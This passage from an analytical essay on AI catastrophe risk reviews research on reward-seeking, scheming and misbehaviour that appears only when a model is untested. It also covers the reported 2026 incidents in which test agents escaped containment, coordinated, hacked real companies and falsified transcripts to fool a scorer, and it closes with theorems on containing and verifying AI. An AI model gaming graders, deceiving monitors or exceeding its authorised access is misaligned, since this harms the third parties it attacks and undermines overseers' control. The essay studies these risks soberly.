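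*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum essay, uses the role-playing objection to explain why the misbehaviour spreads. It suggests that the model infers from its training what kind of character it is supposed to be, then acts like that character everywhere. Its best evidence is Anthropic's finding that telling the model during training that the bad examples are bad can stop the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the examples stay the same. This is much easier to explain if the model is inferring a role than if cheating simply damages it.

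If the essay is right, this kind of misbehaviour depends on cues and may be fairly easy to change, so it is less like the fixed long-term goal that premise 3 needs. It is still an unintended result of training. The remedy is imperfect, because Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models treated this way still generalised badly.

### Siding with the grader

A model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, distinguished between the two by changing what a model "believed" about its grader and measuring how much its behaviour changed.

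The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and minutes of meetings. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model could not imitate what it read. If the copies then behave differently, and each does what it thinks its grader rewards, the model is *reward-seeking*. The researchers used training to give the models these beliefs because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test.

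They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could not finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
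|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed mainly because it believed the grader wanted honesty. Its honesty in that condition was real but seems to have depended on who was grading. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

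The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, the results hardly changed during training, which suggests that o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

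The team checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

The team's own evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, on short and fairly simple tasks. The team also cites a related finding by Anthropic, that Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the o3 experiment's method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking,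 or the invented documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own method many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. For now, the o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weak evidence that it usually does.

The result makes premise 2 more likely but supports premise 3 much less. A model that wants a high score on its present task has a short-lived aim, which it could satisfy without taking over anything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that do well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their test cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The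 second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lost power over it. Either kind would pass most safety tests, so the finding also makes passing them weaker evidence of safety.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

Reward-seeking can grow even though no developer asks for it, and an equation from evolutionary biology helps to explain how. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every possible output by a weight *w*, which is higher for outputs that earned more reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let *s* be 1 for outputs that show some trait and 0 for the others. The share of outputs with the trait, *T*, then changes by

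Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average weight and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to earn more. This is a form of the Price equation. The grader does not appear in it except through *w*, so a trait will spread if it merely accompanies whatever the grader rewards. If 10% of outputs show the trait and their weight is on average 20% higher than that of the others, the share rises to 11.8% after one step. After twenty such steps it is 81%.

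*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation in an artificial system. Reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and a trait that had no effect on reward was correlated with that quality. The equation closely matched the trait's rise. A trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread. This is only limited reassurance about language models, because they give almost any text some probability, although training cannot reinforce a trait so rare that it never appears.

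In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a fuller framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework and reports tests on several reinforcement learning processes. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, proposes that variety in training may be one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely. As variety grows, a trick that works on one kind of task gets less practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if training is varied enough.

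Developers usually add variety to training to correct unintended goals. Putting the coin in different places would have corrected the agent that ran to the right. If the hypothesis is correct, the same method could encourage reward-seeking, because an agent that works out what the grader rewards will find the coin wherever it is. That makes premise 2 somewhat more plausible for future systems. But developers who can measure the pressures that favor a trait may be able to change them before the trait becomes common.

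### Incoherent failures

The experiments so far seem to show models pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that capable models will more often fail by pursuing nothing in particular. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that remains when many attempts are averaged, and variance is the part that comes from scatter between attempts. The *incoherence* of the model's errors is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

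The team measured this on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models in one family made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

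If that is right, premise 3 is less likely to be true, because an AI that keeps changing course is unlikely to carry out a plan to take power. Such a plan would require a long sequence of actions, and the models were least consistent over long sequences. The result gives no reason to worry less about accidents, or about gradual catastrophes that don't require a single plan.

However, incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. A rise in incoherence therefore does not mean that models are losing the ability to pursue a goal. A single aim can also produce different outcomes, as when a chess player who always tries to win plays a different game each time.

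The tasks also had clear right answers, and the team believes that training rewarded the right things. It warns that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Reward-seeking is such a case, and a model that breaks its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under another is not behaving at random. The two sets of results probably describe different failures. Models are erratic when a task is too hard for them, and more consistent when they can do the task but their training has favoured the wrong way of doing it.

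Averaging can also remove some incoherence. When the researchers averaged several of a model's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An AI acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again, but it can check a plan several times before it acts.

### Training misbehaviour away

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training can reduce this sort of behaviour. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then looked for covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. In one test, a model would face bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Covert behaviour fell by a large factor, but not to zero.

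That is real evidence against the strongest form of premise 2, in which developers can do nothing useful about a system's unintended behaviour. How much evidence depends on whether the models knew that they were being tested. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate *d* in the rest. The researchers will measure a rate of

*m* = (1 − *r*) × *d*

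Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of all tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 8%. If training only teaches it to recognise 95% of them, the measured rate will fall sixteenfold, to 0.5%, although the model will be just as likely as before to misbehave when it does not suspect a test. Nobody has shown that this extreme case describes OpenAI's models, and some of the improvement was probably genuine. But Højmark and colleagues report that the 2025 training generalised significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training, as this explanation would predict.

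Training can spread good behaviour as well as bad. In 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. According to OpenAI, this made the models better aligned, including in fields not used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This makes premise 2 less likely, because it suggests that developers can influence how a model behaves even in situations they did not anticipate. However, a reward-seeking model might also do well on tests of alignment, so the evidence would be stronger if the team also ran a test like the one for o3.

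*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. A model's ordinary score could stay the same or even improve as the shortcuts became more common, so a developer who watched only the score would have no reason to intervene.

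In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These experiments are compatible with both judgements. They show that developers can greatly improve the behaviour of models that people can test and correct, but none tests a model that could prevent its own correction.

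Even a genuine reduction in unwanted behavior can leave many failures. If training cut a behavior from one task in ten to one in a thousand, a system that handled a million tasks a day would still do it a thousand times a day. A company can tolerate a thousand badly written reports, but a single successful attempt by an AI to escape its developers' control might be irreversible.

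## Incidents and the record of systems in use

In 2026 AI agents got out of test environments and broke into real companies' computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed a case between July 21 and August 5. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls them the first publicly confirmed cases of leading AI models attacking real organisations without authorisation. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests, so the models had instructions to break into something.

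### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had set its agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises. Each one asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises got onto the internet and set up a shared message board, where they discussed how to cheat. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

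Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any exercise, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

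The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, although one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May. OpenAI then quarantined the research model, delayed its largest training runs and tightened the isolation of its tests. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during tests of this kind.

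The transcripts were far too long for the three independent investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth, from January. In each case Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation, in an exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

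| Claude model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library | 15 real systems ran it, and Claude got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 other targets when it could not reach its own | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
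| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Attacked a real target after failing to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and told the victims once it had identified them. The first two companies it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate.

At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and a reckless pursuit of the task. The research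 model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic found encouraging, but in most reruns it also carried on. However, a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

Meta's case is the least documented. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model was attempting a similar exercise, also run by Irregular, when it broke into a company that Meta has not named. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model changed the company's internal systems. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* notes that Meta began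 an investigation and promised to publish a full account.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was given internet access deliberately, rather than by mistake, and took a series of unauthorised actions. Axios' *AI's agent alignment problem* describes a case outside any hacking exercise. An Australian asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it exploited a security flaw to reserve places for him months further ahead than the system allowed. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

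### Predicted behaviour or ordinary security failure

People who fear AGI can fairly say they predicted this. Instrumental convergence implies that an agent with an ordinary goal may seek access and resources that nobody offered it. OpenAI's agents collected credentials, pooled their computing power and falsified records of their own actions to pass a test, though nobody had asked them to do any of this. Many wrote that the attack was unauthorised and joined it anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incidents to warning signs of lost control that the institute had already listed. In 2025 the institute ran exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

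Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. Six months before the July incident, the typical known case was a single agent tampering with a test of its code. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says she feels that the July incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from that starting point. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit later models and gradually take control of the company's research. She also fears that the next warning will be harder to see. The July agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, but they were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

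The "50%" figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how far away a takeover is. The incident is strong evidence that agents will seek means that nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence that they have ambitious long-term goals, because nearly everything they did was aimed at passing a test. However, some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others, which a model trying only to maximise its own score would not do. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of training its models to work in teams, and the same training might explain why agents took risks for each other. If so, this is another case of training producing behaviour that developers did not intend.

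In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident. She thinks attributing intent to the models excuses OpenAI and also makes its products look powerful. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers it more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

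OpenAI's follow-up work gives good support to the view that ordinary safeguards can make such incidents less likely. The agents ran without many of the protections that its customers' models have. OpenAI repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Irregular could have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's by closing a connection. The known damage consisted of stolen data, altered or deleted records and cleanup costs, and was modest by the standards of computer crime.

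A failure of containment explains how the models were able to act as they did, but not why they did. The incidents can therefore be ordinary failures of containment and also show that the models would do things their developers had tried to train out of them.

The security account does not establish that developers will contain later systems. After agents crashed one of its internal services in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, and agents had a new message board running on it within days. Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI's abilities, told PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that the lack of oversight alarmed him most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles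 Perrow, who used it for accidents that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually produce, however careful their operators are. If that description fits, the incidents were ordinary, but people should expect more of them.

### A billion users and no catastrophe

More than a billion people use AI, and it has not caused a global catastrophe. Many of those people have tried hard to make it misbehave, and companies have given it access to their code, email and money. Some earlier fears also mostly did not come true. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it might be misused, then released it nine months later without any notable disaster.

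This record counts against a theory only if the theory made a different record likely. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to each of two theories. On the first, AI of the present kind has a 20% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. On the second, the chance is practically zero. Four safe years had a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, on the first theory and nearly 100% on the second, so the person's confidence in the first should fall to about 29%. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from a superintelligence, which could win a conflict with humanity. Their theory predicted a safe record so far as firmly as the sceptics' did, so the record is hardly evidence against it.

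The large number of users is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They share a small number of models, and a fault that appears only when a model has a real chance of taking power would stay hidden in every conversation. A tendency can be very rare in the record as a whole but common in the few situations that bring it out. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Even for the systems that produced it, a record without failures can only put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate.

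The record is still evidence against the expectation that systems like today's would cause disaster, and using these systems has given developers practice at finding and correcting faults. In the same recreated exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to take severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but progress has not been steady, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5 more worrying than the older Opus 4.7.

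Safe use of one system is also some evidence that the next will be safe, if the next is only slightly more capable. A bridge that has carried ten-tonne lorries for years will probably carry one of eleven tonnes, but that doesn't show it will carry one of a hundred. How reassuring the record is therefore depends partly on premise 1, because an intelligence explosion would take AI far outside the tested range before people had any experience there.

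### Other species, other technologies and nuclear weapons

Both sides also appeal to history. A historical comparison is informative if the cause of the earlier outcome is also present in the new case. It is more informative if there are several independent examples, and if nobody chose them for their outcomes.

Those who fear AI often point to the large animals that humans drove to extinction, mostly without meaning to. Humans did this because they were better at planning and cooperating, and AI could do the same to people if it surpassed them at both. But people build AI, choose what it learns and run it on machines they can switch off, while mammoths had no such control over humans. For example, on July 12 a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack soon faded. Evolution also shaped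 humans to compete for food and land, whereas an AI's aims depend on its training. The comparison also relies on a single species, whose effects on others varied, since rats, dogs and wheat have benefited greatly from people. The extinctions show that a more intelligent competitor can be fatal without being hostile, but they are too limited a basis for estimating how likely that is.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI as "a separate species" and prefer to compare it with electricity and the internet. This comparison can draw on many past technologies, which is an advantage over the comparison with humans. People feared some of these technologies and learned to manage them, usually by studying accidents and changing the design. That method fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. It is also easy to choose only technologies that turned out well for this comparison.

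Individual cases can also be hard to interpret. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating new diseases. They later resumed the experiments under safety rules, and no epidemic followed. We can't tell from that outcome alone whether the fear was groundless or the rules worked. Manufacturers had used gases called CFCs as safe refrigerants for more than forty years when chemists realised in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase them out. The case shows that a long safe record can mislead, and that people can correct a global mistake when it unfolds slowly.

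Nuclear weapons have been in the world since 1945, and nobody has used one in war since that year. Optimists see this as proof that people can live with a technology able to destroy civilisation. Pessimists point to the near-misses, such as the night in September 1983 when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles. If there were *k* near-misses, each with an independent chance *q* of leading to war, the chance of getting through them all was

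(1 − *q*)^*k*

The chance of surviving ten near-misses is about 90% if *q*, the chance that each one ends in catastrophe, is 1%, and about 35% if *q* is 10%. Surviving all ten therefore favours the lower risk by only about 2.6 to 1, and could owe a good deal to luck.

The comparison is useful because near-misses provide evidence about disasters that have never happened. But the two technologies work and spread differently. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent can look for ways around its safeguards. Governments keep warheads locked up and hope never to use them, while AI companies want people to use their products as widely as possible. Copying a model is also far easier than making a bomb. However, the comparison also makes the 2026 incidents look worse than they were. Petrov's superiors controlled weapons that could have killed many millions of people within hours. The agents that attacked Hugging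 Face had no such weapons and were trying to pass a test, so *q* for a global catastrophe was close to zero. The attack is better evidence about how often containment fails than about how close humanity came to disaster.

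## Mathematical results on whether AI can be made safe

The containment failures of 2026 had ordinary causes, such as an internet connection that should have been closed. Some computer scientists argue that no engineering, however careful, could ever guarantee the containment of a sufficiently advanced AI. They base this on theorems about computation that are older than AI. Others want engineers to build only AI systems that are mathematically proven to be safe. Both sides accept the theorems but disagree about what they imply for the systems that people might build.

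### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines which will happen, for any program and any input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has not stopped after a year might still stop later. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one will never stop, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this.

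Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

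In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything a program might do. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is whether a program will ever harm someone. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and some of these, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, are easy to check.

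### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether running a program on a given input would harm people. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I* and does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world.
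2. If *T* stops, it does something that harms people.

The first step cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*. We could then find out whether *T* halts on *I* by applying Harm to HaltHarm. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add the assumption that it could run any program that any computer can run, with the state of the world as its input. Containing it would mean blocking it whenever there was reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, which no algorithm can do correctly in every case.

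Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They write that people will, at best, have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This rules out certainty but sets no minimum level of risk, so an error rate of one in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99.99%, argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable in a broader sense. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gathers arguments that people could not reliably confine a powerful AI or prove it safe. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how much the machine interprets its orders. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under *explicit* control brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under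 *aligned* control, it works out why the passenger wants to stop and finds a suitable place. Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself what would be best for the passenger, and may not stop at all.

An AI that follows orders literally is dangerous, but the less literally it follows them, the more it decides for itself. This dilemma seems to be the most persuasive part of Yampolskiy's case, and it does not depend on a theorem.

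His formal proof is less persuasive. It covers only explicit control and relies on the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine ordered to "disobey" can neither follow the order nor break it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, acknowledge that the proof works only under "degenerate conditions". The same argument applies equally to a human employee, and even to a person's control over themselves. Most employers manage without perfect control in this sense, so its absence is little evidence of danger.

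Their survey lists more than 40 limits relevant to AI and sorts them into five kinds: limits on deduction, such as Rice's theorem; limits on induction, because a finite amount of evidence fits many theories; limits of indistinguishability, because different inner workings can produce identical behaviour; trade-offs between desirable properties; and problems that would take too much computing power. Some entries are weaker than their names suggest. "Unpredictability", for example, means that people cannot precisely predict every action of a superhuman system, but less precise predictions may still be possible and useful.

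Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, partly because people do not know the axioms of the physical world. But they add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) likewise uses the work of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that a sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable, and that people should manage misalignment because they cannot eliminate it. Neither paper shows that the remaining risk must be large.

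### One program and all programs

Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". The theorem rules out only a procedure that is never wrong, so one could still be right about a great many programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

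One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as much as possible before they halt, and no general procedure for finding them can exist. To show how hard even small programs are to predict, the paper mentions about 40 machines with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, including those machines, with a computer-checked proof.

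The theorem also depends on a strict definition of containment, which requires the guard to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. It does not rule out a guard that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard would let no harmful action through, but it might block so many harmless ones that the AI was hardly useful.

Engineers can also design a program so that the proof is easy. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of an image classifier that should report how probable it is that a picture shows a cat. The trained network *f* might produce any number, so the engineers clip its output:

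*g*(*x*) = min(1, max(0, *f*(*x*)))

If *f* always halts and returns a number, then max(0, *f*(*x*)) is at least 0, so the smaller of that number and 1 must lie between 0 and 1. This one-line proof doesn't require understanding *f*, which might contain a billion adjustable numbers.

Melo and colleagues want to extend this method to alignment. Suppose people could write a *judge*, a program that decides whether any given output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. In principle, engineers could then run every possible input through the network and the judge, but a 40-character message has 320 bits and so about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values. Running the judge on each output as it appears, and replacing any that fails with a harmless default, takes far less computation and guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge.

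An AI agent works in a loop and may never halt, so Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They note that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A misaligned agent could do a lot of damage before its counter ran out, and the scheme depends on having a good judge.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the idea of using restricted programs, and argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within the limits that make verification possible. CSER replies that even an AI that surpassed people at everything they routinely do would not need to run arbitrary programs, and that engineers could build it not to. That seems right, but it shows only that such an AI is possible. Companies now sell agents that write and run their own code, and the agents that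 attacked Hugging Face were running programs that nobody at OpenAI had foreseen. The theorem comes much closer to describing those systems than the ones CSER has in mind.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be impractically long, but argues that no procedure can verify a property for all finite systems at once. Verifying a self-modifying AI would seem to require such a procedure, because nobody knows which system it will become.

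The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will have the same status, safe or unsafe. This is another application of Rice's theorem, here to whether a program keeps a property when it changes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe, and that such a system is no longer general. Adding a second AI to supervise the first would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself need an auditor.

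The theorem is sound, but the paper's conclusion is too strong. The theorem applies only if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and developers could choose a rule that never does. For example, a system might rewrite *f* every night but be unable to alter the clip around it. Its behaviour could keep changing for ever, but its output would stay between 0 and 1 as long as each new *f* halted and returned a number. The argument about supervisors has a similar gap, because a program that checks proofs can be small, fixed and much less capable than the AI that finds them. The paper does show that developers who let an AI rewrite everything, including its safeguards, cannot rely on a general test to approve each change in advance.

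### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that an AI should have to supply a proof that its proposed action is safe before the action can go ahead, so that people don't have to work this out themselves. This could work even if nobody understood the AI, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro describe building AGI to meet provable requirements as the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI.

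Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would need:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

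An AI that balances an electricity grid is a simple case. The world model would cover power stations, weather and demand, and the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Because nobody knows exactly how the grid will behave, the engineers might use a whole set of models. The verifier would then have to show that

*P*_*M*(the specification fails) ≤ *ε* for every model *M* in the set

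where *P*_*M* is the probability according to model *M* and *ε* is the highest risk that society will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the public should ideally help to set that limit.

They argue against relying on tests because tests can miss serious faults. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They also cite bridges as a precedent for improving safety through better theory. About a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later understood structures well enough to bring failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because an AI, unlike a bridge, could look for weaknesses in the engineers' calculations.

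### What exists in 2026

People can already verify some important software. CSER cites a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. HACMS, an American military research programme, showed about a decade ago that formally verified software could be made meaningfully secure, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nobody has produced a comparable guarantee that a leading general-purpose AI model will not cause a catastrophe.

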